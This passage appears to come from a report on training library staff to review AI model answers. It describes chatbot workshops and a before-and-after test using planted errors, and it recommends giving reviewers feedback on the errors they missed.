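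Practical courses can teach how an assistant works. *Library-Led AI* (Rodriguez, Szydlowski and Cai, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop at San José State University in which people with no coding background build a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. In another workshop, participants use a tool that puts the same question to a language model ten times, and can change the settings that control how much the answers vary. Participants see that one good answer doesn't guarantee another, but completing a workshop doesn't show that they will notice a wrong answer at work.

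To measure that, a library can have staff review 20 answers before a course, 20 different ones afterwards and another 20 two months later. Each set should contain five errors of similar difficulty, and staff should rate their confidence in each verdict. If confidence rises from 60 to 85 percent but the average number of errors caught rises only from 2.0 to 2.3, the course has mostly made staff more confident.

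The simplest and most promising exercise is to show reviewers, soon after each session, which planted errors they missed. Such feedback was the decisive factor in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues. Ordinary review rarely provides it, because nobody tells reviewers which errors they approved. Users need a shorter lesson, placed beside the assistant by the library, on how to open the cited page, check its date and reach a librarian.
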